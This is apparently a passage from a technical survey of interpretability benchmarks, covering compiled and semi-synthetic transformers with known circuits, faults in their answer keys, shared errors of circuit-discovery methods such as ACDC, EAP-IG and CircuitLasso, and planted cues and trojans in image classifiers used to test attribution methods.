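Tracr doesn't accept selectors joined by "and" or "or", partly because translating them automatically would break the one-to-one match between selectors and attention heads. Researchers rely on that match to turn a program into a list of components.

### Why compiled weights look unlike trained ones

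Trained networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Tracr instead reserves separate dimensions for every variable throughout the network, even if only one layer uses it. Most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are therefore zero, and each feature lies along a single axis. Compiled transformers also lack layer normalisation, which rescales activations in most trained transformers, and their attention patterns are almost all-or-nothing.

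These properties make the test easy, which may inflate some methods' results. A method could succeed by inspecting one coordinate at a time, which would fail on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes so that features no longer line up with coordinates. They regard a good result on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not as validation.

They also tried compressing the compiled networks. They froze the weights and trained one matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program still worked in six dimensions instead of 14. A program for sorting numbers also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compiled version uses one dimension for each possible position to store a number's destination, while the compressed version seems to store the destination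 as a single number. The compressed network therefore uses a slightly different mechanism, and the compiler's description of the circuit no longer matches it exactly.

Few people write RASP, so researchers also had few programs to compile. Thurnherr and Scheurer's *TracrBench* (2024) compiled 121 transformers with known mechanisms, some from programs written by language models and the rest from programs written by hand. The language models' success rate fell quickly as the programs became harder. *TracrBench* recommends the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and the transformers' weights differ greatly from trained ones.

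### Training a network around a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, used gradient descent to train new transformers to copy the mechanisms of compiled ones. Each new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled network usually has one or two. For each compiled head, they picked a random head in the same layer of the new network to play its role, and they matched MLP layers in the same way. The key lists the edges of the unmatched heads as absent.

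The training method builds on interchange interventions, which replace activations in the same way as activation patching. The network runs on one input, the base, with some activations replaced by their values from a run on another input, the source. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues developed, makes the same replacement in the compiled network and the new one, and penalises the new one if their outputs differ.

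Suppose the fraction program has "x a c x" as the base input and "a a a x" as the source input. Replacing the first MLP layer's output on the base with its output on the source changes the compiled network's answer from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The new network can match this only if its own first MLP layer carries the information about which tokens are "x".

IIT never intervenes on the spare nodes, so nothing stops them from affecting the output. Imagine that the planted node computes 3x + 2 while two spare nodes compute x and −x. The spare contributions cancel and the network passes every IIT test, but replacing just one of them changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which replaces the activation of a spare node and penalises any departure from the correct answer. The full loss of this strict version (SIIT) has three parts:

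Loss = w₁ × (mismatch with the compiled network when both have the same planted node replaced)
 + w₂ × (error when a spare node is replaced)
 + w₃ × (error when nothing is replaced)

The w₁ term makes the planted nodes affect the output as intended, the w₂ term stops the other nodes from affecting it, and the w₃ term keeps the ordinary outputs correct. For the main models, w₁ and w₃ were 1 and w₂ was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Training continued until, on validation data, both networks gave the same output after every replacement of a planted node and no replacement of a spare node changed the output. This took between one and eight hours per model on one graphics processor. Such thorough training also left the networks with very small gradients, which could affect methods that rely on gradients.

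The strictness loss still allows a spare node to add a constant to the output, since replacing a constant with the same constant changes nothing. The original version also replaces only one spare node at a time, so spare nodes can learn to compensate for one another. To discourage this in later models, Gupta and colleagues gave each spare node a 50% chance of replacement and replaced all the chosen ones together.

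InterpBench contains 86 models. Gupta and colleagues count 16 main cases that they evaluated, 69 later additions (59 of them from TracrBench programs), and one model that performs indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. Case 19, which removes repeated tokens, is in both the main list and the list of additions, so there may be one fewer distinct program than these counts suggest.

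### Testing whether the planted circuit is really there

Gupta and colleagues measured how often replacing each node changed the network's output. In the 16 main models, no spare node changed more than 9% of outputs, and nearly all changed none. The largest effect was in case 3, the same fraction program that Lindner and colleagues compiled. But in networks trained with plain IIT, some spare nodes had large effects, so an answer key based on the compiled program would have been wrong.

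They repeated the test with other kinds of replacement. Substituting each node's average activation gave nearly the same result, but substituting zero did not. In case 4, which subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, half of the unlisted nodes changed at least 75% of outputs when set to zero, and one changed all of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable. The constants that the strictness loss permits may explain at least some of the effect, since setting a node to zero removes its constant. Whatever the cause, two methods that rely on zero replacement could report the same unlisted nodes, and the key would count these as shared false positives.

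A harsher test replaces all the unlisted nodes with their averages at the same time. The 14 classification models then kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. In case 3, accuracy fell to zero with a tolerance of 0.05 and was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, which is a wide margin because the correct answer is a fraction between zero and one. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many nodes together can push activations outside their normal range, and they expect realistic models to have the same problem. The test therefore doesn't prove that the key is wrong, but the planted circuit alone does not reproduce the model's answers precisely.

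### The 2026 extension

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) put 30 more TracrBench programs through the InterpBench procedure to get cases for training a network to recognise circuits. They reloaded each trained transformer from its saved weights and compared its behaviour with the source program's on held-out inputs. Twenty-one failed, one program did not compile within the time limit, and eight passed. Anyone who trains new cases should therefore expect to discard many. Discarding failures helps keep the answer key accurate, but it also favours programs that are easy to train, which may have simpler circuits.

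Tan and colleagues also checked the existing InterpBench collection. One released model was defective, and 48 others had the same circuit as one of eight models that they kept. Many of the later InterpBench programs just apply a function such as a cube or a cosine to each number, which probably explains much of the duplication. From 84 InterpBench cases and their own eight additions, they ended up with 41 cases in 23 groups of related programs. InterpBench's 86 models therefore offer much less independent evidence about error correlation than 86 unrelated models would, and a cluster bootstrap should resample these groups.

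The circuits are also small. In the 16 cases that Tan and colleagues held out for testing, the median network had 262 possible edges. The median planted circuit had 18 edges and the smallest had two. A table of misses with 100 planted edges would need several circuits of median size, or dozens with two edges.

### How an answer key can be wrong

A key may list components that the network doesn't use. InterpBench's case 8 returns its input unchanged, and replacing the value of one of the nodes in its key with a value from another input has no effect on the output. A method that leaves out this node's edges describes the network correctly, but those edges are counted as misses. The opening example in this section shows how such entries can create a correlation between accurate methods.

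The key can also have the opposite fault and omit edges that carry information. Suppose it omits 20 such edges, and two methods both report all of them. Each method also reports 50 of the 980 truly absent edges, independently of the other. Scored against the key, each method has 70 false positives, and the two share about 23, compared with about five expected by chance. Phi is 0.27, even though the key is wrong about only 2% of the edges it treats as absent.

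Gupta and colleagues trained and validated their networks on whole nodes, replacing the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers during training, but they scored circuit-finding methods on edges. The edge list comes from the compiled program, and the trained network may send some information along an edge that the program does not have. An attention head also has separate query, key and value inputs. (Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it moves.) SIIT does not control which of these inputs the network uses, so Gupta and colleagues merged them before scoring. A ground truth that is correct for whole heads may be unreliable for a head's individual inputs.

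Several circuits can also work equally well. Tan and colleagues note that a subgraph can preserve a model's behaviour without containing the edges of the known circuit. If a network has two sufficient pathways and the answer key treats them as a single circuit, two methods that each find a different pathway will both be marked incomplete, although each has found a working mechanism. If two methods find the same pathway and the key omits it, they will also share false positives.

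Circuits worked out by hand can have any of these faults. Gupta and colleagues tested the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small on 10,000 prompts. Replacing a listed node changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, versus 0.9% for an unlisted node, and some unlisted nodes mattered more than some listed ones. They left out the first MLP layer because the original analysis did not cover it and the published key does not list it. Replacing that layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time. If methods were scored against the published key, every method that correctly reported the layer would get the same false positive.

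### Choosing between the three kinds of network

Compiled transformers have the most exact answer key, because the compiler determines every weight. They are useful for checking a method's code, since a method that fails on the fraction program probably has a bug or a basic flaw. They are less useful for measuring error correlation, because the components outside the circuit do nothing. This leaves few plausible wrong answers, so the methods may make too few false positives to compare.

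Semi-synthetic networks such as InterpBench's are better for this purpose. Their weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks (a later section examines how closely), and their spare heads give methods plausible ways to make mistakes. However, their key is only as reliable as the interventions that enforced it, and each network performs one small task.

Of the three, only hand-analysed circuits come from language models trained in the ordinary way. However, Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for such models. Hand-analysed circuits are also poorly suited to measuring the mistakes that patching methods share, because analysts usually support these circuits by intervening on activations. If the analysts overlooked a component because a backup pathway hid it, an automated patching method may well overlook it too, and its answer will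 be counted as correct.

It makes sense to use semi-synthetic networks for the main measurement, compiled networks as a preliminary test, and hand-analysed circuits as supporting evidence. Error correlations from the three should stay in separate tables, since the networks' answer keys fail in different ways.

### Newer compilers and test networks

Some researchers work from trained weights back to a program. Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes, restrict training to weights that correspond to a valid RASP program. *Weights to Code* (2026) proposes the Discrete Transformer architecture and extracts programs from its trained weights by testing hypotheses and fitting formulas. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies transformers that Gao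 and colleagues trained with most weights forced to zero, so that the remaining weights form compact circuits. Gradient descent determines the mechanism in all three approaches, so the networks are more natural test cases in that respect. But unless the restrictions guarantee an exact conversion, the extracted program is an interpretation that a researcher would have to validate before using it as an answer key.

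Language models can also write weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), several of them read the description and source code of a game, decided what each unit of a small network should compute, and set the weights. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights and six of the 32 units in its first layer. Some weights were as large as 1,000, which made its units work like on/off switches. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) applies a similar approach to transformers, without a compiler or a special programming language. This approach could produce test networks much faster than writing RASP by hand. The designer's explanation would serve as the answer key, but a researcher would need to check that the weights work as described. Networks this sparse may be as unrepresentative as Tracr's.

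Other compilers put a mechanism inside an existing language model. QwenPU and Qwenputer compile a simple processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, and *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) extends QwenPU to embed the calculations of a trained network, whose output enters the text as ordinary tokens. Using an existing model is closer to the situation most users of interpretability care about, where a mechanism sits among many others. However, LM2 places its calculations in layers added to the host model, so a method might find them just by noticing that those layers are unusual.

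Circuit keys don't suit sparse autoencoders, which extract features rather than edges. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate autoencoders on InterpBench because each model performs one task and has too few features. The compressed Tracr networks suit them better, because the researcher knows the original features and the matrix that compressed them. In the fraction program compressed to eight dimensions, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept separate dimensions, the network discarded tokens that were irrelevant to the task, and the features for position overlapped. The features found by an autoencoder trained on those activations could be checked against the known ones. Lindner and colleagues propose using such networks to study how to reverse superposition.

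Similar answer keys might work for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that each do something recognisable. Tracr builds a network's weights from a separate block for each operation, so the correct components are known before compression. As with the sorting program, a researcher would still have to check that compression has not changed the mechanism.

### Testing the key before scoring any method

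These checks cost little compared with running several interpretability methods, and each targets a fault described above.

- Reload the saved weights and compare the network with its source program on inputs that played no part in training. The defective InterpBench model shows that even published networks need this.
- Replace each listed node with its value from another input and record how often the output changes. Then do the same for each listed edge. Mark any that have almost no effect as doubtful.
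- Replace each unlisted node on its own, then random groups of them, then all of them together. Groups can reveal backups that single replacements miss, especially in InterpBench's 16 main models, whose training replaced only one spare node at a time.
- Test the unlisted edges between listed nodes too, since node replacements may not reveal them.
- Repeat the tests with average and zero activations. If only zero matters, look for a constant contribution, and be careful with methods that use zero replacement.
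- For numerical outputs, set the tolerance before looking at the results and compare it with the range of correct answers.
- Search for a different subgraph that preserves the behaviour equally well. If there is one, mark the edges on which the two circuits disagree as ambiguous.
- Score every method at the level where the training or the compiler enforced the key, which for InterpBench means whole heads.
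- Group networks that share a circuit or a program template, so that duplicates do not count as independent cases.

The researcher should finish these tests before seeing any method's results, because afterwards they may be tempted to blame the key for a favoured method's errors. They should then label doubtful and ambiguous edges but keep them in the data. Calculating phi with and without these edges shows whether an apparent correlation depends on a few questionable entries. In the opening example, leaving out the ten unused edges reduces phi from 0.29 to zero.

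## Shared mistakes of circuit-discovery methods on known circuits

Researchers can check a circuit found by one method against a circuit found by another. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that they chose the main methods in their CircuitKIT library partly to let users do this. For three methods, published results on 16 networks with known circuits put limits on how much their mistakes could coincide, but don't show how much they do.

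### How each method scores an edge

All the methods discussed here use pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. The network shows the behaviour of interest on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt differs in the detail that matters, so the network gives a different answer. A metric, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, measures how much of the behaviour remains.

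ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts with every edge in place and tests them one at a time. It replaces the information flowing along an edge with the corrupted version and checks the metric. If the metric stays within a set tolerance, ACDC removes the edge for the rest of the search. Otherwise, it restores the edge. Each test uses the network left by earlier tests, so the order of testing can affect the result. ACDC needs one run of the network per candidate edge, which makes it slow on large models.

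EAP estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient. If a is the clean activation at the start of an edge, a′ is the corrupted one, and g is the slope of the metric with respect to the input at the end of the edge, then:

EAP score = (a − a′) · g

EAP calculates g on the clean prompt only, which gives scores for all the edges at once. EAP-IG calculates g at m points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one and uses the average:

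EAP-IG score = (a − a′) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m)/m

Tan and colleagues note that versions of EAP-IG differ in whether they interpolate the input embeddings, the activations of components or the strength of each edge.

Subnetwork probing attaches an adjustable gate to every edge or, in another version, to every node. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to close as many as possible while preserving the network's behaviour. The final gate values are the scores.

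CircuitLasso, the method proposed in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, does not replace any activations or calculate gradients through the network. It runs the network on the clean and corrupted prompts, records the activations at each location and averages them over token positions. It then uses linear regression to predict the activations at each location from those at all earlier locations:

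minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

X holds the recorded activations and A holds the regression coefficients. The second term penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A nonzero coefficient indicates a dependency between two activations. The paper calls the regression a stand-in for the network's real computation and warns against reading its coefficients as exact causal effects.

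Averaging over positions discards some information. In the fraction program from the previous section, the inputs "x a c x" and "a c x x" are both half "x", so `is_x` has the same average for both. But the average of `frac_prevs` is 0.58 for the first and 0.21 for the second. A regression on averages can't use `is_x` to explain that difference, although it may still find the connection between the two variables.

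Regression can also connect features that merely occur together. Among sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso linked one for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. The paper attributes this to sentences in the data that contain both.

### The same circuit under six calculations

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Two edges carry the numbers x and y into a component that outputs x + y, capped at 1. Both numbers, and therefore the output, are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either edge alone is enough to produce the right output, and the answer key lists both.

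| Method | What happens | Edges reported |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge alone | The output stays at 1 both times | Neither |
| ACDC | The first edge tested has no effect, so ACDC removes it, and then the second one matters | One |
| EAP | The clean total of 2 is above the cap, so the slope is zero | Neither |
| EAP-IG | The slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each edge scores 0.5 | Both |
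| Subnetwork probing | One open gate preserves the output, so the penalty closes the other | One |
| CircuitLasso | x and y are identical on every prompt, so the regression cannot separate them | One or both |

Patching and EAP have two misses in common here. ACDC and subnetwork probing each miss one edge, possibly the same one.

Tan and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an interaction between edges, which they define as the effect of patching two edges together minus the sum of their separate effects. In the example, patching x or y alone doesn't change the output, but patching both changes it by −1, so the interaction is −1. Circuit-discovery methods commonly give each edge a single score, which can't represent an interaction directly. EAP leaves the interaction out because it uses only the slope at one point, while EAP-IG divides it among the scores of separate edges.

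The methods may also share mistakes because they share inputs. The CircuitLasso experiments compared three methods on the same prompts. If those prompts never exercise part of a circuit, the regression is no more likely to find it than the gradient methods are.

### Average scores in 2024 and 2026

When Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench in 2024, they ran five methods on it: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and the edge and node versions of subnetwork probing. Tan and colleagues reran all five in 2026 on 16 networks held out from training their own method. Fifteen came from InterpBench and one from their own additions. Each of the 16 came from a different group of related programs.

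Their main measure was the edge AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted edge scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. A method that ranks edges at random gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The table also gives precision (the share of reported edges that are planted) and recall (the share of planted edges reported) when each method may keep no more edges than the planted circuit has. The last column shows how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full network's, averaged over circuits of many sizes, where lower is better.

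| Method | AUROC, median | AUROC, mean | Precision, median | Recall, median | Departure from full behaviour, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

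The AUROC figures are much higher than the recall figures because planted edges are rare. If 15 of a network's 250 candidate edges are planted, an AUROC of 0.975 means that a planted edge ranks below about six of the 235 absent edges on average. That is enough to push many planted edges out of the top 15. In the reruns, every method's median recall was below 0.6 at the size of the planted circuit, leaving many misses that two methods might share.

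Performance also varied between networks. EAP's mean AUROC is 0.06 below its median, so it must have done much worse on some networks than on a typical one. Tan and colleagues report the spread across networks for their own method, a graph neural network trained on other networks' known circuits. Its median AUROC, calculated from circuits of ten fixed sizes, was 0.946, and the middle half of its results ran from 0.841 to 0.980.

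The ranking of methods depended on how AUROC was calculated. The table uses every available score threshold, which puts ACDC first. EAP-IG had the highest median with the ten fixed sizes, which Tan and colleagues treat as their main evaluation. They caution that the table's curves for ACDC and subnetwork probing come from at most 16 settings plus two endpoints, whereas the other methods have one point for every distinct score.

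Subnetwork probing on edges was second only to ACDC at preserving the network's behaviour, but it ranked planted edges much less well than the gradient methods did. Its gates are trained to preserve behaviour, and a circuit can do that without containing the planted edges. Subnetwork probing and EAP-IG therefore measure somewhat different things, so a disagreement between their circuits need not mean that either method has failed at its own task.

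The graph neural network is not an independent check on EAP either, because its inputs include the clean activations, corrupted activations and gradients that EAP combines. It might still learn to correct EAP's mistakes.

These figures don't show whether two methods fail on the same edges. ACDC and EAP-IG have almost the same median AUROC, but they could miss all the same edges or entirely different ones.

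### Errors case by case

The CircuitLasso paper gives more detailed results, with counts of missed and false edges on the 16 main InterpBench networks. The counts are averages over three trials, so some are fractions. In the table below, "2 + 1" means two missed edges and one false edge, and cases with identical results share a row.

| Case | Planted edges | EAP | EAP-IG | CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
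| 8, 26, 33, 36, 37 | 2 each | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 20, 34 | 2 each | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 29 | 2 | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| 35 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 11 | 3 | 1.67 + 0.67 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 |
| 19 | 3 | 3 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 0 |
| 18 | 6 | 4 + 1 | 2.33 + 0.67 | 3 + 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.67 + 1.33 | 2 + 0 | 2.33 + 0 |
| 21 | 8 | 7.33 + 5.67 | 6 + 5 | 6 + 5 |
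| **Total** | **53** | **35.67 + 13.67** | **26.33 + 8.67** | **30.33 + 7** |

The paper does not calculate joint errors. The totals above and all the joint figures below are arithmetic on its table. (For CircuitLasso on case 19, another of the paper's tables gives 3.33 errors in total where this one gives 3, which is too small a difference to matter.)

EAP missed 67% of the planted edges, CircuitLasso 57% and EAP-IG 50%. Every method missed at least one edge in every case. In case 13, all three missed the whole circuit and reported two false edges. In six other cases, all three missed one edge and reported no false edges. One of these is case 8, where the misses may come from the unused node in the answer key.

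In every case, EAP-IG missed no more edges than CircuitLasso, and CircuitLasso missed no more than EAP. The table is consistent with nested mistakes, where CircuitLasso misses every edge that EAP-IG misses plus four more, and EAP misses all of those plus about five more. It is also consistent with much less overlap.

The paper's main averages also cover a 17th network, trained for indirect object identification. Across all 17, the mean number of errors was 3.61 for EAP, 3.16 for CircuitLasso and 2.98 for EAP-IG. Subtracting the errors in the 16 cases above from the totals leaves about 12 errors on the 17th network for EAP and about 16 for each of the other two methods. EAP made the most errors on the small circuits but apparently the fewest on this one, so the pattern in the table may not hold for other circuits.

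### How many misses could coincide

In case 26, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso each missed one of two edges, but the table doesn't show whether they missed the same one. In case 29, CircuitLasso missed both edges, including the one EAP-IG missed. In case 21, each missed six of the eight edges, so they had at least four misses in common.

Across all 16 cases, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso share at least 11 misses. This minimum consists of three in case 13, four in case 21, two in case 19, and one each in cases 29 and 35. They share at most 26.3 misses, because all of EAP-IG's misses could be among CircuitLasso's.

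The number of joint misses expected by chance depends on whether we assume independence across all edges or within each case. Pooling all 53 edges gives 26.33 × 30.33 / 53 = 15.1. However, some networks were harder than others for both methods, so it is better to apply the formula within each case and add up the results. Case 18, for example, contributes 2.33 × 3 / 6 = 1.17, and the total over the 16 cases is 17.3.

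| | EAP and EAP-IG | EAP-IG and CircuitLasso | EAP and CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest joint misses possible | 14.7 | 11.0 | 18.3 |
| Expected, independent across all 53 edges | 17.7 | 15.1 | 20.4 |
| Expected, independent within each case | 20.0 | 17.3 | 23.6 |
| Most joint misses possible | 26.3 | 26.3 | 30.3 |
| Phi, lowest to highest possible | −0.25 to 0.69 | −0.31 to 0.86 | −0.17 to 0.81 |
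| Correlation of recall across cases | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The last row shows how the share of planted edges found in each case correlates between methods. The correlations are fairly high, so the methods tend to do badly on the same networks, but they are weak evidence about individual edges. For EAP-IG and CircuitLasso, differences in difficulty between networks raise the expected number of joint misses only from 15.1 to 17.3. The remaining nine or so possible joint misses depend on which edges the methods missed within each network.

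EAP and CircuitLasso have the highest correlation, although EAP uses gradients and CircuitLasso does not. EAP and EAP-IG, which are closely related, have the lowest. With only 16 cases, the usual 95% intervals run from about 0.2 to 0.9 for EAP and EAP-IG and from 0.5 to 0.9 for EAP and CircuitLasso, so the order may be due to chance. The correlation between EAP and EAP-IG is low partly because EAP-IG found exactly half of the edges in all nine two-edge circuits, which left little variation to correlate with EAP's results.

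The three methods must have missed at least 10 of the 53 planted edges (19%) in common. This minimum holds without any assumption about how their misses overlap. If the misses were independent within each case, we would expect nearly 15 shared misses. Someone who accepted every edge that any of the methods reported would still lose the edges that all three missed.

Adding CircuitLasso's results to EAP-IG's could reveal many more edges or none. EAP-IG alone found about 27 edges. Together, the two methods found between 27 and 42, or about 36 if their misses were independent within each case.

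### Whether the cut-off caused the misses

EAP-IG reported exactly one edge fewer than were planted in 14 of the 16 cases, where the number reported is the number planted, minus misses, plus false edges. It reported three edges in case 3, which had four, seven in case 21, which had eight, and one in each two-edge circuit.

A two-edge circuit presumably has one edge into a component and one out of it, so neither edge alone can carry information from the input to the output. It seems unlikely that edge scoring alone would keep three different methods from recovering a complete circuit in any of 16 networks, most of them tiny.

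The cut-off may have stopped one edge short. The paper does not explain how scores were turned into circuits. A method that reports one edge too few must miss at least one planted edge, however well it ranks them. EAP-IG reported no false edges in 12 cases, so its ranking may have been perfect in those cases, with the missing edge next on the list.

Alternatively, the key may list an edge that the methods could not return, perhaps because the software that ran them represents the network differently from the software that wrote the key. Every method would then miss that edge in each network, and the table would contain 16 joint misses unrelated to how well the methods identify edges.

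If this second explanation is right and we remove one such edge from each case, EAP-IG misses about 10 of the remaining 37 edges and CircuitLasso about 14. The two methods share between 6 and 10 of these misses, compared with about 4 expected if misses were independent across the 37 edges. Phi is between 0.25 and 0.78. Most of the remaining misses are in cases 13, 19 and 21, where both methods do badly. Allowing for a fault in the evaluation would therefore lower the miss rates, but there would still be good evidence that the two methods struggle on the same networks.

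Tan and colleagues' reruns provide some evidence that EAP-IG can find most of these edges. When it could keep 10% of a network's edges, its median recall was 1.0. They also chose the cut-off more carefully, using separate validation networks to decide, for each method, between taking the top-scoring edges and a greedy procedure, and between raw and absolute scores. An edge that works against the behaviour can have a large negative score, so only absolute scores would rank it highly. Even so, EAP-IG's median recall was 0.58 when it could keep only as many edges as the planted circuit had. A better cut-off would probably reduce the misses in the CircuitLasso table but not remove them.

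### Shared false edges

False edges are fewer but matter more to anyone who relies on agreement between methods. All seven of CircuitLasso's false edges are in cases 13 and 21, with two in the first and five in the second. EAP-IG also reported seven false edges in those cases, split the same way, and only 1.67 elsewhere.

If each of the two networks has 100 absent edges that a method might report, we would expect the two methods to share 2 × 2 / 100 + 5 × 5 / 100 = 0.29 false edges by chance. They could actually share anywhere from none to all seven, and even three would be strong evidence of a common cause. The table barely constrains phi for false edges, which could be anywhere between about zero and 0.9.

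The main reason to run two methods is that an edge both report should be more credible, but the published counts are not enough to determine whether this was true of EAP-IG and CircuitLasso. About 75% of the edges that EAP-IG reported were real, and about 76% of CircuitLasso's. If they missed as few of the same real edges as possible and shared all seven false edges, they agreed on about 7 real edges and 7 false ones, and only 51% of those edges were real. If they shared no false edges, all of the edges they agreed on were real.

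The worst case is unlikely, because it requires the methods to agree on many false edges and as few planted ones as possible. If the methods missed planted edges independently within each case but shared all seven false edges, 66% of the edges they agreed on would be real, which is still lower than for either method alone.

The false edges are concentrated in two of the 16 networks, cases 13 and 21. The methods may share a weakness that only some circuits expose, or the answer keys for these two cases may omit paths that the networks use. Starting with these two networks when running the checks from the previous section would take little effort and would cover 16 of the 35 errors that EAP-IG made and 16 of the 37 that CircuitLasso made.

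### What a record of each edge would settle

A file with one row per candidate edge and one column per method would replace these ranges with single numbers. If it also contained the scores, it would show whether the missing edges scored just below the cut-off. It would also show whether the same position in the circuit, such as the edge into the output, was missing each time.

The 53 planted edges would be enough to detect a strong overlap. If we shuffle CircuitLasso's misses at random within each network, the number of misses it shares with EAP-IG averages 17.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. An observed total of 21 or more would be unusual by chance, and the maximum of 26 would be very strong evidence that the overlap isn't due to chance. A total of 18 or 19 would be inconclusive, and we would need more networks, which should come from different groups of related programs.

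Collecting the data should not take much computing time. On one graphics processor, EAP averaged 34 seconds per network, EAP-IG 49 seconds and CircuitLasso 16 seconds, so running all three once on the 17 networks would take less than half an hour. ACDC and subnetwork probing would take longer, because ACDC tests edges one at a time and subnetwork probing trains its gates separately for every network.

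The CircuitLasso paper does not link to code or per-edge results. A researcher could rebuild the regression from its description but would have to guess the rule for choosing the final edges, so the results might not match the published counts. Tan and colleagues have released their code, so their reruns are the better starting point. If the code does not save per-edge scores, a researcher would have to add that step and rerun the methods.

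Seth and colleagues also provide ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG in one library with a common output format. That format stores scores for nodes or individual neurons, so comparing edges would take extra work. Comparing whole nodes would be easier and would match the level at which InterpBench's training enforced the planted circuits, but it would give fewer items per network, which makes the shortage of independent cases worse.

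Researchers could reduce that shortage by including all the methods in a single table. ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, both versions of subnetwork probing and CircuitLasso would give 15 pairs to compare on the same edges. Researchers could then compare the pairs that share components with those that do not. If EAP and EAP-IG share many more mistakes than EAP-IG and CircuitLasso do, the gradient approximation is a likely cause. If every pair shares about the same number, the cause is probably the circuits, the prompts or the answer key.

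## Planted triggers and shortcuts in classifiers

Feature attribution methods score each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, for its influence on the output, whereas the methods in the previous section search for connections inside a network. For an image, the scores form a picture called a saliency map, and the answer key is usually the set of pixels that a planted cue covers.

### Making a classifier depend on a known cue

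A network might ignore a cue that predicts the label, as in the watermark example from the first section. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark, which trained networks to tell dogs from birds in images where the background always matched the animal. Its designers treated the background as the only correct thing for a method to highlight. But a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone. If several methods had highlighted the animal, the benchmark would have recorded a shared error, even though the methods may all have been correct.

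Their own procedure keeps each image's label with probability r, flips it otherwise, and then adds the cue according to the new label. When r is 0.5, the original picture carries no information about the label, so a network can do better than guessing only by using the cue. They applied this to photographs of bird species, with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so these must have relied almost entirely on the cue. Because only one class had the cue, a network could also use its absence, and the answer key therefore covers the region in every image where the cue appears or would have appeared.

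In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a classifier that recognises a thousand kinds of object. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face. Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. They planted the trojans by changing the labels of a small fraction of the training images. On new images, the triggers' success rates ranged from 92 to 98% for patches, 82 to 100% for styles and 31 to 43% for objects.

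### How attribution methods performed

Zhou and colleagues tested five saliency methods on their bird classifiers, and none consistently assigned nearly all of its score to the cue. The best was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect on the output as features are added in different orders. On average, it assigned 69% of its score to a region that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. Watermarks were often easier to detect when present than when absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because methods that alter the input can easily hide a watermark but can't easily draw a missing one. Those methods are therefore likely to miss the cue together on some images without the watermark.

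Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on images with patch triggers and measured how closely each map correlated with the patch's position. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, beat the edge detector consistently. Five others did modestly better on average. These six included five of the six methods that alter the input and measure the output, but only one of the ten gradient-based methods. This suggests that the gradient methods share a weakness, although the averages don't show whether they failed on the same images.

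In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark of small black images that may contain a letter, a large box and a small box. They trained networks on seven rules for labelling these images and tested ten saliency methods, some in several variants. When the label depended on one object, most methods gave that object more than half of the credit on average, although its share fell as more objects appeared. When the label depended on several objects, almost no method met this threshold on every type of image.

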